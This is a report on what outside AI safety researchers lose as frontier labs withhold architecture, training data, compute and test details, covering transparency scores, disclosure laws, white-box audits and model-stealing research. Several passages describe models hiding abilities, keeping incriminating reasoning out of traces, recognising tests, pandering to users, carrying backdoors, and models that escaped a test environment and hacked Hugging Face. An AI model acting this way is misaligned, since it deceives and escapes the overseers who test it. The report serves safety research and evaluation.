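# What External Safety Researchers Lose When Frontier AI Labs Stop Disclosing Technical Details

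## Disclosure, access and the outside researcher

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or close to the limit of what the technology can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build such models, and people in the field call them labs. Outside the labs, a loose community of researchers studies the harm the models could do. Some ask whether a model could help a novice make a weapon, others whether it might deceive its users or cheat on the tests meant to catch it. Their answers depend on how the lab built and tested the model, and the labs now keep much of that information to themselves.

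### How a lab makes a model

Developers start with an architecture, the plan of the network. Most leading models are transformers, in which data passes through many layers of small connected units and a mechanism called attention lets the model focus on the most relevant parts of the input. Each connection has a strength, called a weight or parameter, and together the weights determine how the model behaves. The technical details at this stage are the number of layers and weights and how the layers fit together.

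Developers set a model's weights by training it on data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes how they collect this data from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out harmful or private content. Only the lab knows exactly which sources it used, in what proportions, and what the filters took out.

In pre-training, the lab feeds this data to the model, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes a mistake. A language model at this stage learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The usual measure of its size is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes.

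Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned a great deal but is not yet much use as an assistant. In post-training, the lab may train the model further on chosen examples, and it uses reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward can come from people's preferences, or from an automatic check where an answer is either right or wrong, as in mathematics or code. Safety researchers care a lot about what a lab rewards, because a model rewarded for appearing well behaved may learn only to appear so. Many models also learn to write out their working before they answer, and the lab decides who may read this text, called the reasoning trace.

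During development, a lab saves copies of the model, known as checkpoints, and alternates between training and testing until the results satisfy it. Outsiders normally see only the last checkpoint. Until recently, even organisations that tested models by agreement with a lab often received only that checkpoint, shortly before release, according to *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) by Apollo Research, which is one of those organisations.

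Finally, the lab combines the model with other software, such as filters that block harmful requests, and releases it, usually through an API. Customers use this interface to send text to the lab's computers and get text back, while the weights stay with the lab. Some developers instead release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A lab can also use a model internally without releasing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the public knows especially little about this internal use.

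### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

In 2020 a lab could still routinely publish most of these details. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, a model ten times larger than any earlier one of its type, and gave its dimensions, data sources and training settings. An appendix calculated the training compute, and readers can check the result. Each token takes about six operations per parameter, two in the forward pass through the network and four in the backward pass. Multiplying six by 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens gives 3.14 × 10²³ operations, which matches the paper's figure.

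The paper also disclosed a mistake. OpenAI had tried to remove from the training data any text that appeared in the tests used to evaluate the model, because a model that has seen the questions may score too well. A bug made the filter miss some of the overlaps, and retraining would have cost too much. Brown and colleagues therefore reported, for each test, how many questions overlapped with the training data and how the model scored on the clean questions that remained. On a reading test named DROP, more than nine in ten questions overlapped, and the score fell from 36.5 on the whole test to 29.5 on the 638 clean questions. They attributed the drop to a difference in the kind of question left over, since the matching documents contained only the reading passages and none of the answers. Readers who doubt that explanation can use the published counts to dispute it.

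OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains pages of exam results but only one short paragraph on how the company built the model. OpenAI described GPT-4 as a "Transformer-style model" trained on public and licensed data and refined with reinforcement learning from human feedback. It gave "no further details about the architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction" or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

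| Detail | GPT-3 paper, 2020 | GPT-4 report, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 175 billion parameters in 96 layers | Withheld |
| Training data | Five sources, with token counts and shares (filtered web pages 60%) | "Publicly available data" and licensed data |
| Hardware | V100 chips in a Microsoft cluster | Withheld |
| Training compute | 3.14 × 10²³ operations | Only as a ratio, with GPT-4 set to 1 |
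| Training method | Batch sizes, learning rates and other settings | General method, no settings |
| Overlap between tests and training data | Counts and new scores for each test | Statistics for each exam and benchmark |

As the last row shows, GPT-4's report did disclose some details. For instance, OpenAI admitted that parts of a benchmark called BIG-bench had accidentally slipped into the training data. The GPT-3 paper was also incomplete. It identified two of its five data sources only as Books1 and Books2, "internet-based books corpora", so outsiders could not tell which books they contained. Still, the row on compute shows that the two disclosures differ in kind. OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final error rate from training runs that used a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the compute, and it plotted the curve. Because the curve's scale is in fractions of GPT-4's compute,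 readers can see that the method worked but not how much compute was involved. OpenAI has continued to withhold details. Its 2026 system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking (a system card is the document in which a lab reports a model's tests and safeguards) sums up the sources of the training data as the public internet, partners, and users or human trainers.

Directly after the refusal, OpenAI said it planned to give further technical details to "additional third parties who can advise us" on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. It had ended public disclosure of these details and proposed sharing them with selected third parties instead, a difference that has mattered ever since.

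### Disclosure, access and assurance

Disclosure means publishing information so that anyone can read and check it. Access means letting chosen people use a model or see information that the lab does not publish. Both let people see evidence. Assurance is a trusted party's word that something is safe, and a person can receive it without seeing any evidence.

Suppose a lab shows its training data to one evaluator, which studies it and reports "no problem found". The evaluator learns about the data, and the lab gets an endorsement and perhaps a useful second opinion. A government or business customer gets a reason to worry less, but how good that reason is depends on details the report omits, such as what the evaluator looked for, how much of the data it saw, and whether it could have published the opposite finding.

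A university researcher gains very little when an outside evaluator with access to a model reports only that it found no problem. The researcher may want to know whether the model's high score on a hacking test reflects skill or memory, which means searching the training data for the test's questions. Or they may suspect a kind of fault that nobody had thought of when the evaluator examined the model. The evaluator's report helps with neither. If the lab had disclosed the data, the researcher could have searched it, and so could anyone who doubted the researcher's result.

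A lab could also publish an enormous dataset that nobody competent ever examines, which would be disclosure without assurance. In arguing for auditing, Brundage and colleagues make a similar point, that many safety details need expert judgement to interpret, and that in other industries the public relies on auditors who read confidential records and publish conclusions. They describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they regard as the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company says. At the highest, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that.

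METR's November 2025 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how much outside evaluators can depend on what a lab tells them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, could run the model on its own tasks and read the reasoning traces, but only OpenAI had the facts needed to judge whether the results could be taken at face value. A model that had learned in training to hide its abilities, or to keep incriminating thoughts out of its traces, would have passed the same tests. When METR asked about this, OpenAI answered that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, that training had put no direct pressure on the model to disguise misaligned reasoning, and that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results. METR concluded that the model was a low-risk step beyond its predecessor for the two dangers it had examined, namely AI that speeds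 up AI research more than tenfold and AI that can keep itself running beyond human control.

METR printed a summary of OpenAI's answers beside that conclusion and wrote that it had "not independently verified these statements" and assumed them true. One entry states only that OpenAI shared confidential information related to METR's assumptions, so the public cannot read or check that assurance. A reader who accepts the conclusion is trusting METR and, through METR, OpenAI. This is better than trusting OpenAI alone, because METR tested the model and the list shows where the testing stopped. In its earlier *Progress Report* (2025), METR wrote that such a checklist had raised its confidence in its GPT-5 results. But a checklist of a company's answers is weaker evidence than the records behind them.

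Outside reviewers who are given access sometimes find problems with a lab's claims. METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on automated AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. The evidence METR saw included an unpublished supplement and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. Although the public could not see this evidence, it benefited from METR's warning about the argument built on it.

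In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some, "like compute or training information", is commercially sensitive. Instead, it gives selected evaluators deep access, and they publish evidence and conclusions. This may well give the public better-founded conclusions, but it doesn't help a researcher who wanted the compute figure for a different study.

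### Who the outsiders are

Most academics have black-box access: they can send a model inputs and read its outputs, as any customer can. They also read what the labs publish. When they need white-box access, which means inspecting or changing the weights and the activity inside the network, they generally turn to open-weight models. Nonprofit research groups often work the same way. So does most of the field, since most outside assessments rely on public information and products, as Brundage and colleagues observe. That information rarely includes the exact conditions of a test, and readers can rarely tell from it whether a company softened or withheld a bad result.

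Two government institutes, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models before release, and by the same account they have found safety problems that developers then fixed. Commercial firms have also begun evaluating models. Anthropic's evaluators include the consultancy Accenture, alongside METR and SecureBio.

Outside researchers differ most in whether they have an agreement with the lab. An independent researcher studies a lab's models without a contract, while a contracted evaluator is an outside organisation that tests them under one. The same organisation can be both. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen model evaluations. Twelve are labelled "Partnership", all of them for OpenAI or Anthropic models. The other three, on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, had no company involvement.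 METR accepts no payment for this work, though labs have given it access and free use of their models.

Researchers who evaluate a model under contract with a lab get more evidence but accept restrictions on what they can publish. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the raw reasoning traces and a version of the model without the usual safeguards. It signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published text. METR reported that this review changed none of its conclusions. It also warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and that readers should not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Independent researchers don't need such approval, but they have less to report because they lack this access.

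Independent researchers also don't know what the labs have already found. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay that draws on conversations with current and former lab employees, describes outside teams choosing projects by guessing what the labs are doing internally. Some repeat studies that a lab has already done, while others skip an obvious question because they wrongly assume a lab is working on it. The essay acknowledges that its account of the labs' motives is partly speculation, but these problems would arise whatever the motives were.

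How much outsiders would find if they could see more is harder to establish. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* argues that outside experts can catch errors in safety tests that well-meaning companies miss, and suggests that they might have noticed the flattering behaviour of a GPT-4o update that OpenAI's own tests let through. Perhaps they would have. The answer probably differs from one kind of information to another, and the labs hold back at least five:

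- the architecture of a model and its weights
- the data that went into training
- the amount of training compute
- the setups behind published test scores, and the reasoning traces
- the records of training runs, including earlier checkpoints, and of the lab's own use of its models

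## How much the labs disclose now

The best record of what AI companies publish is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and several other universities have compiled three times since October 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that people adapt to many tasks, so every frontier model is one. The index covers four of the five kinds of information listed above, but includes very little about the fifth, the records of training runs and internal use.

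### How the index works

The index consists of 100 yes-or-no questions, each worth one point. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) has 34 questions about the resources behind a model (data, computing power, methods), 30 about the model itself and 36 about its distribution and use. For example, a company gets one point for publishing the amount of computing power used in its final training run and another for measuring and publishing the overlap between its training data and its tests. Two members of the team score every answer separately and settle disagreements by discussion. In 2025 their first scores agreed in 89.4% of 1,300 cases. Each company then sees a draft and can dispute it or add information. In 2025 this step raised the average score by almost ten points.

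The index's source of information has changed from year to year. In 2023 the team searched for public information itself. The next year, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) asked companies to write their own reports, and 14 of 19 agreed. The average score rose from 37 to 58. Much of that rise came from information the companies had never published before, which was worth 14 points on average. In 2025 only 7 of 23 companies agreed to report, and the team compiled reports on six more, including Anthropic and xAI.

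All points count the same, so a company earns as much for publishing a chart of how it organises its staff as for disclosing its training compute. It can also earn some points by explaining that it doesn't hold the information and naming the supplier that does. A safety researcher therefore learns more from the scores on separate subjects than from the totals.

### The scores

The 13 companies in the 2025 edition averaged 40.7. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. The table shows total scores for the leading labs, with IBM and the Chinese developer DeepSeek for comparison. The last four columns show points on particular subjects in 2025.

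| Company and model scored in 2025 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Training data (of 17) | Compute (of 9) | Model information (of 4) | Risks (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | – | 64 | 95 | 17 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 36 | 51 | 46 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 40 | 47 | 41 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| OpenAI, o3 | 48 | 49 | 35 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| DeepSeek, R1 | – | – | 32 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
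| Meta, Llama 4 | 54 | 60 | 31 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | – | – | 14 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

On the 30 questions about training data, compute and the model's basic properties, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together earned 10 of a possible 90 points. They earned most of their points on usage policies, release procedures and safeguards.

IBM answered every question about the resources behind its model and put the cost of building one of its Granite models at about $10 million, which is very little by frontier standards. Wan and colleagues observe that the models thought to have used the most compute come from the developers that disclose the least about it. IBM's score shows that a company can publish all of this, but it is weaker evidence about what a frontier lab would lose by doing the same for a far more expensive model.

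On several subjects nearly the whole industry is silent:

- No company publishes the overlap between its training data and its tests, as OpenAI did for GPT-3 in 2020.
- Only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, publish the compute used in the final training run.
- Eight of the 13 companies disclose nothing about the size or make-up of their training data, and only IBM names its sources of licensed data.
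- Only IBM releases the code and prompts that would let an outsider repeat its risk tests.
- No company publishes detailed figures on how much people use its main model.

Companies disclose much more of what customers need. All 13 publish terms of use and a log of changes to the model, and 12 publish results on what the model can do. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Wan and colleagues suggest that one reason for the gap is that good capability results help sell a model, while a published risk could help someone sue the company.

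Labs that release their models' weights can still score poorly. DeepSeek, Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba all describe the architecture of the models that the team scored and let people download them, yet none scored above 32. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examines sixteen notable open releases and finds none that comes with the full recipe for its training data.

### How much of the fall is real

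Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that the average transparency score fell from 57.9 in 2024 to 40.7 in 2025. Part of the drop comes from a change in which companies were scored, rather than from companies disclosing less. The five companies or groups that dropped out after 2024 had averaged about 63, while the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5.

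The average score of the nine companies in both editions fell six points, from 55.3 to 49.2, so the change in line-up accounts for the other eleven points of the overall fall. Much of the six-point fall comes from the French developer Mistral, whose score dropped from 55 to 18, partly because its main model had open weights in 2024 but not in 2025. The other eight companies fell by only about two points on average, because large gains by IBM and Writer offset most of the losses elsewhere.

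The team also kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged. Of the rest, 55 were new and 36 were reworked versions of old ones, often stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point by clearly describing several things its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had deliberately trained for. Anthropic and Mistral also wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, which probably lowered their scores, because a company can include unpublished facts in its own report and an outside team can't. A company that disclosed the same amount in both years could therefore easily have lost several points.

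Better evidence of a decline comes from individual answers, where the same company was asked much the same question twice. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. AI21 Labs reported a training set of 1.2 trillion tokens and training compute of 6 × 10²³ operations for one model, but neither figure for the next. Meta at first gave both the type and the number of its chips, and later gave only the type. OpenAI had explained how its reviewers and automated systems enforce its usage policies, but the document for o3 contains far less about this.

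So the leading labs probably disclosed less in 2025 than in 2024, but by much less than 17 points. The evidence that disclosure is low is much stronger than the evidence for how far it fell. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that companies became less cooperative. In 2024, 74% of the companies the team approached agreed to write a report, compared with 30% in 2025.

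The latest edition, from December 2025, scored models that companies were offering in May 2025. For newer models, outsiders must rely on the documents that the labs publish with each one.

### Late reports and longer system cards

Some of those documents have come late or not at all. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, although it had published a detailed one for Llama 2. Google released Gemini 2.5 well before its model card (another name for a system card) and technical report. According to Stanford HAI, British lawmakers then questioned Google about its public promise to publish such documents. Until a late card appears, independent researchers don't know what the developer found, and they may spend the first weeks repeating its work while people are already using the model.

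Labs now publish system cards regularly, and some are very long. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website for comparing them, lists 28 from nine developers between April 2025 and September 2026, including nine from OpenAI and seven from Anthropic. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra is about 28,000 words long.

Most of what the labs add concerns what a model can do and how dangerous it might be. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra the highest rating, "critical", for cyberattacks under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own system for assessing severe risks. A lab that wanted to hide bad results would be unlikely to publish that rating. The labs disclose less about how they make their models. Wan and colleagues found that model cards and technical reports generally leave out essential facts about the model, such as its size and architecture. OpenAI described the training data for GPT-5.4 in one line in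 March 2026, which suggests that longer cards have not changed this. The cards also tend to give too little detail about test conditions for an outsider to repeat the tests.

A system card can also omit an assessment that the company has promised. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, promising to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contain no tiers. OpenAI did apply its Preparedness Framework, but that framework has no category for loss of control. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accuses OpenAI of breaking Californian law at least three times in this way.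 OpenAI says that it is confident it complies, and that the newer framework explains how its existing practices fit the rules.

### What the law compels

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require AI developers to disclose information, but none of these laws makes labs publish a model's architecture or training compute. The table lists the main duties as of late 2026.

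| Duty | Who must comply | Protection for trade secrets | Date and status | What an independent researcher sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: summary of training data | Companies that offer a general-purpose model in the EU | The official template asks for limited detail | Applied from August 2025, with penalties from August 2026; models already on sale have until August 2027 | The summary |
| EU: technical documentation | The same companies, with an exception for some open models | Regulators must keep it confidential | Same dates | Nothing, unless the company chooses to publish it |
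| California, SB 53: safety framework, and a report with each new model | All frontier developers must publish the report; only the largest must publish the framework and include risk assessments in the report | The developer may redact, but must describe and justify the cuts | In force since January 2026 | The redacted versions |
| California, SB 53: incident reports, and summaries of risk from internal use | Frontier developers; only the largest must send the summaries | Public-records law does not apply to them | In force since January 2026 | Anonymous, combined information about incidents, from 2027 |
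| California, AB 2013: summary of training datasets | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians | No express exemption, but a high-level summary is enough | In force since January 2026 | The summary |
| New York, RAISE Act: safety framework and incident reports | The largest frontier developers | The developer may redact the framework | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect in January 2027 | Nothing yet; later, the redacted framework |

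#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers to give some information to the public and some to the regulator. The public gets a summary of the training content, based on a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The template covers the main types of source, including large public datasets and the websites that contributed the most text. Developers can state the amount of data in very broad ranges and need to say little about data they licensed privately. A researcher could learn from the summary that a lab had used a certain public dataset, but could not search the training data for test questions.

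The technical documentation covers much more of what the labs withhold, including the architecture, the number of parameters, the training process and the compute. Companies must keep it up to date and give it to the AI Office on request, but they needn't show it to anyone else, so this report counts it as access for a regulator rather than disclosure. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, goes only a little further by encouraging companies to consider publishing some of the same information.

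Seven of the 13 companies in the 2025 index, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had signed the whole code by the end of that year. xAI had signed part of it and Meta none, though the Act still binds both. Signatories, including xAI, scored 11 points more on average than the other companies. Wan and colleagues doubt that the code caused the difference, because it came out halfway through their work. They expected the compulsory data summaries to raise later scores, and had matched some of their questions to the EU's template to measure the effect. That prediction remains untested because there is no 2026 edition.

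#### California

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies in full to companies that pass thresholds for training compute and revenue. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it. With each new model they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Other frontier developers must also publish a report with each new model, but it need not cover risk assessments. The penalty for a violation can reach $1 million.

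The companies write the rules that bind them, which gives them some reason to promise little. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are", Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan and Forlini. Still, the complaint against OpenAI shows that even modest disclosure helps outsiders hold a company to its rules. Because OpenAI had to publish its framework, a small nonprofit with no contract or special access could compare it with the system cards and look for the missing tiers. Anyone who doubts the complaint can repeat the comparison. But the Midas Project could only check whether an assessment was there. If OpenAI had published a tier for loss of control, outsiders would still have needed the evidence behind it to judge whether the tier was right.

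Under the law, some of the most useful information goes only to the state. Developers report serious safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the largest developers also send it regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), defends the general approach. It argues that companies have most of the expertise, so the state should let them design their own safety practices, require them to disclose evidence and give public bodies the power to check it. It adds that California still needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. That may well make for better policy, but independent researchers studying the incidents get only what the state later releases in combined form.

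Some incidents fall outside SB 53, California's first AI safety law. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed testing environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not apply. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had opposed, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

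California's other disclosure law, AB 2013, covers many more companies because it has no compute or revenue threshold. Developers must publicly post a high-level summary of the datasets behind their systems, including where the data came from, roughly how much there was, and whether it contained copyrighted or personal material. They can answer in general terms, however, and the law doesn't require them to release the data itself, which researchers might want.

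#### New York, Illinois and Washington

New York's RAISE Act and a law Illinois passed in mid-2026 are similar to SB 53. Under all three, developers must make public how they assess risks and keep their models safe, and must tell the state about any critical safety incident (KPMG, 2026). KPMG suggests that the three laws could become a national standard in practice. If so, independent researchers will gain less than they would from three different sets of requirements, because a lab could largely satisfy all three laws by publishing one framework and sending similar incident reports to each state.

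Supporters of these state laws see disclosure as a sensible first step. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that disclosure suits a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. But the federal government actively opposes state regulation of frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing their requirements, a lab could withdraw its published framework, and outsiders would again have only its voluntary promises to compare with its system cards.

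## Architecture and weights

A researcher who asks a lab to open up its model may want its design, its weights, or the ability to fine-tune it. The design includes how many weights the model has, how its layers fit together, and whether every weight is used for every answer. Having the weights lets the researcher look inside the model. Fine-tuning means training the model a little further on the researcher's own examples. A lab can grant one of these without the others. OpenAI published GPT-3's design but kept the weights, and it later let customers fine-tune models whose size it would not reveal. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets all three.

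### What researchers do with each

Design details matter most when researchers compare models. Nikolić (2026) points out in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* that outsiders who don't know a model's size can't tell whether it beats a rival because of better algorithms, better data or more parameters. Safety researchers have the same problem when they study whether a fault grows or shrinks as models get bigger. They can plot the trend for open models, but they can't place the most capable closed models on it without knowing their size.

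Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from the computation inside it, needs the weights. In a typical experiment, a researcher runs text through the model, records the activations (the numbers that each layer passes to the next) and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some fact from them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) gives the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users. Suppose an auditor worries that a model answers differently once a user mentions being conservative or liberal. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect answers and look for a pattern. With the activations, they can check whether any probe can tell the two kinds of user apart. If none can, the model probably has nothing to base the pandering on. This is better evidence than a set of answers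 that shows no pattern, although a poor probe can miss a difference that is there.

The weights also make it easier to search for failures. With them, a researcher can calculate how a small change to the input would affect the output, and use this to guide the search for a harmful prompt instead of guessing. A researcher can also skip the prompt and alter the activations directly. This helps find backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off, because the researcher doesn't have to guess the trigger.

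#### Absent or only suppressed

When a model refuses to help with a dangerous task, it may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and have learned to decline. The refusal alone doesn't show which. The difference matters because someone who steals the weights or finds the right prompt may get the ability back. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. An evaluator can use the same technique as a test. If an ability appears after too few examples to have taught it, the model already had it.

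Refusals can badly mislead outsiders who try to estimate a model's size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimated the sizes of 201 models from their answers to obscure factual questions, such as the year in which a museum opened. With reasoning switched off, the estimate was about 1.3 trillion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 but only 236 billion for Opus 4.8, a later version. The later versions declined to answer far more often, and a refusal earned no more credit than a wrong answer. Li doesn't conclude that the model shrank. Even though the questions were harmless and had known answers, the scores could not show whether a model lacked the knowledge or declined to give it.

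A lab can avoid refusals by giving an evaluator access to a version of the model without the usual safeguards, as OpenAI did for METR. Independent researchers have had to rely on public fine-tuning services. *AI labs can boost external safety research*, an older survey of what the labs offered, reports that OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 and later GPT-4o, and gave a few academics fine-tuning access to GPT-4 in 2023. It found no public fine-tuning service for Anthropic's models or for Google DeepMind's frontier models.

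OpenAI is now closing its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's schedule, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost the option in May 2026, and those that had not recently used a fine-tuned model lost it in July. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027, according to a notice that a customer posted on the company's forum under the title *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. In another thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a customer remarked that the only models left to fine-tune were versions of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which are much older than the models OpenAI now sells.

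#### When a model recognises a test

Suppose that a model behaves well when a prompt looks like a test, and worse when it doesn't. It will pass every test that looks like one, so running more tests of the same kind will only add to the false confidence. Researchers with only black-box access can try to make the tests more realistic, but they cannot tell when the tests are realistic enough. With the weights, they can look for the internal signal that separates tests from ordinary use, suppress it, and run the same tests again. If the model then behaves worse, the original results were misleading.

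This is harder than testing for suppressed abilities, because fine-tuning works whether or not anyone understands the model, while this experiment works only if the researcher has found the right signal. If the behaviour stays the same, the model may be sound, or the researcher may have suppressed the wrong signal.

### Is black-box access enough for an audit?

Casper and colleagues build these points into a general argument. A language model accepts so many possible inputs that auditors can try only a tiny fraction and must guess which ones matter. A finite number of queries can reveal a failure but can't guarantee that there are none. Auditors also see the whole product at once, so they can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it. A developer that knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault. When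 auditors find a fault, the outputs reveal little about its cause.

They also argue that a weak audit can be worse than none, because it may persuade the public to trust a system that nobody has properly examined. They want every audit to state what access the auditor had, and they want auditors to have more access where the stakes call for more scrutiny. This includes white-box access and what they call outside-the-box access, meaning code, training data, documentation and the results of the lab's own tests. Three of them worked at Apollo Research, which would gain from deeper access, but their reasoning doesn't depend on who presents it.

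In 2021 Google told the EU that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a more careful case, arguing that black-box audits work on any kind of model, carry fewer risks than deeper access, and measure how the system would behave in practice. The paper treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more. Its case seems right for faults that appear in everyday use, such as biased advice. It is less convincing for a model that recognises tests, because such a model can behave differently when it is being audited.

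Casper and colleagues themselves acknowledge that using the weights makes attacks clearly stronger in image recognition but helps less with language models, because text comes in separate tokens that an attacker can't adjust by tiny amounts. Some of the best attacks on language models are prompts that people wrote by hand. White-box methods do find other failures, such as strings of gibberish that no person would think to type. Casper and colleagues also admit that interpretability tools are imperfect and that nobody has yet scaled up a thorough analysis to large models. An auditor with full access to the weights might therefore still miss a great deal.

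Labs worry most about theft. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) concludes that white-box access allows the most accurate evaluations but carries the greatest security risk, because activations and gradients can help someone reconstruct parts of the model. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could run their analyses on the lab's own computers, or at its offices under the same legal duties as employees. They note that employees may be a bigger risk than auditors, because competitors regularly hire them.

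The narrow claim that black-box tests can't rule out hidden abilities or behaviour still holds despite these objections. The claim that white-box access would rule them out is much weaker. It is strongest for abilities that a model refuses to use, where fine-tuning already gives useful results, and weakest for whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Practice has changed little, and in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues described access to model internals as "currently highly limited".

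### What outsiders have worked out from outputs

Some researchers have tried to recover a closed model's design through its API. The best-known attempt, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024), recovered the entire last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. It also found the models' widths (how many numbers pass from one layer to the next), which were 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, it recovered only the width, which OpenAI confirmed was exactly right.

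The attack on OpenAI's models recovered only the last layer, in a mathematically scrambled form, and the researchers saw no obvious way to extend it to other layers. It revealed nothing directly about how many layers the models had, what the other layers did or how OpenAI had trained the models. An interpretability researcher could have done very little with the result.

OpenAI, which had approved the work in advance, confirmed Carlini and colleagues' figure for the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo but asked them not to publish it, and they agreed. In the same month, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), who had found the same weakness independently, published an estimate of about 4,096 in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*.

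OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive before Carlini and colleagues made it public. This protected the models, but it probably also made some model updates harder for researchers to detect. Finlayson and colleagues showed that the same leak could reveal such updates, which matter to anyone trying to repeat an experiment on a model.

APIs have since become more restrictive in other ways, not necessarily because of theft. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores three settings that used to control how random a model's answers were, according to the documentation of OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models. One is temperature, which Li had set to zero for every query. A temperature of zero keeps answers as consistent as possible, and researchers can no longer set it with Opus 4.7.

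#### Estimating size from knowledge

Recent attempts to estimate model size need only ordinary answers. Nikolić tested how well models could continue famous texts such as *Hamlet* and the Bible, on the theory that a bigger model memorises more. Li asked about obscure facts, on the similar theory that a model can't work them out and must store them in its weights. Both calibrated their methods on open models of known size. Nikolić gives only a lower bound for each closed model, while Li gives an estimate and a range that should contain the true figure nine times in ten. The table compares their results for five models that both tested.

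| Model | Lower bound (Nikolić) | Estimate (Li) | 90% range (Li) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 billion | 1.6 trillion | 0.5–5.1 trillion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 405 billion | 0.8 trillion | 0.2–2.5 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 | 111 billion | 1.1 trillion | 0.3–3.4 trillion |
| GPT-5.3 | 217 billion | 1.1 trillion | 0.3–3.4 trillion |
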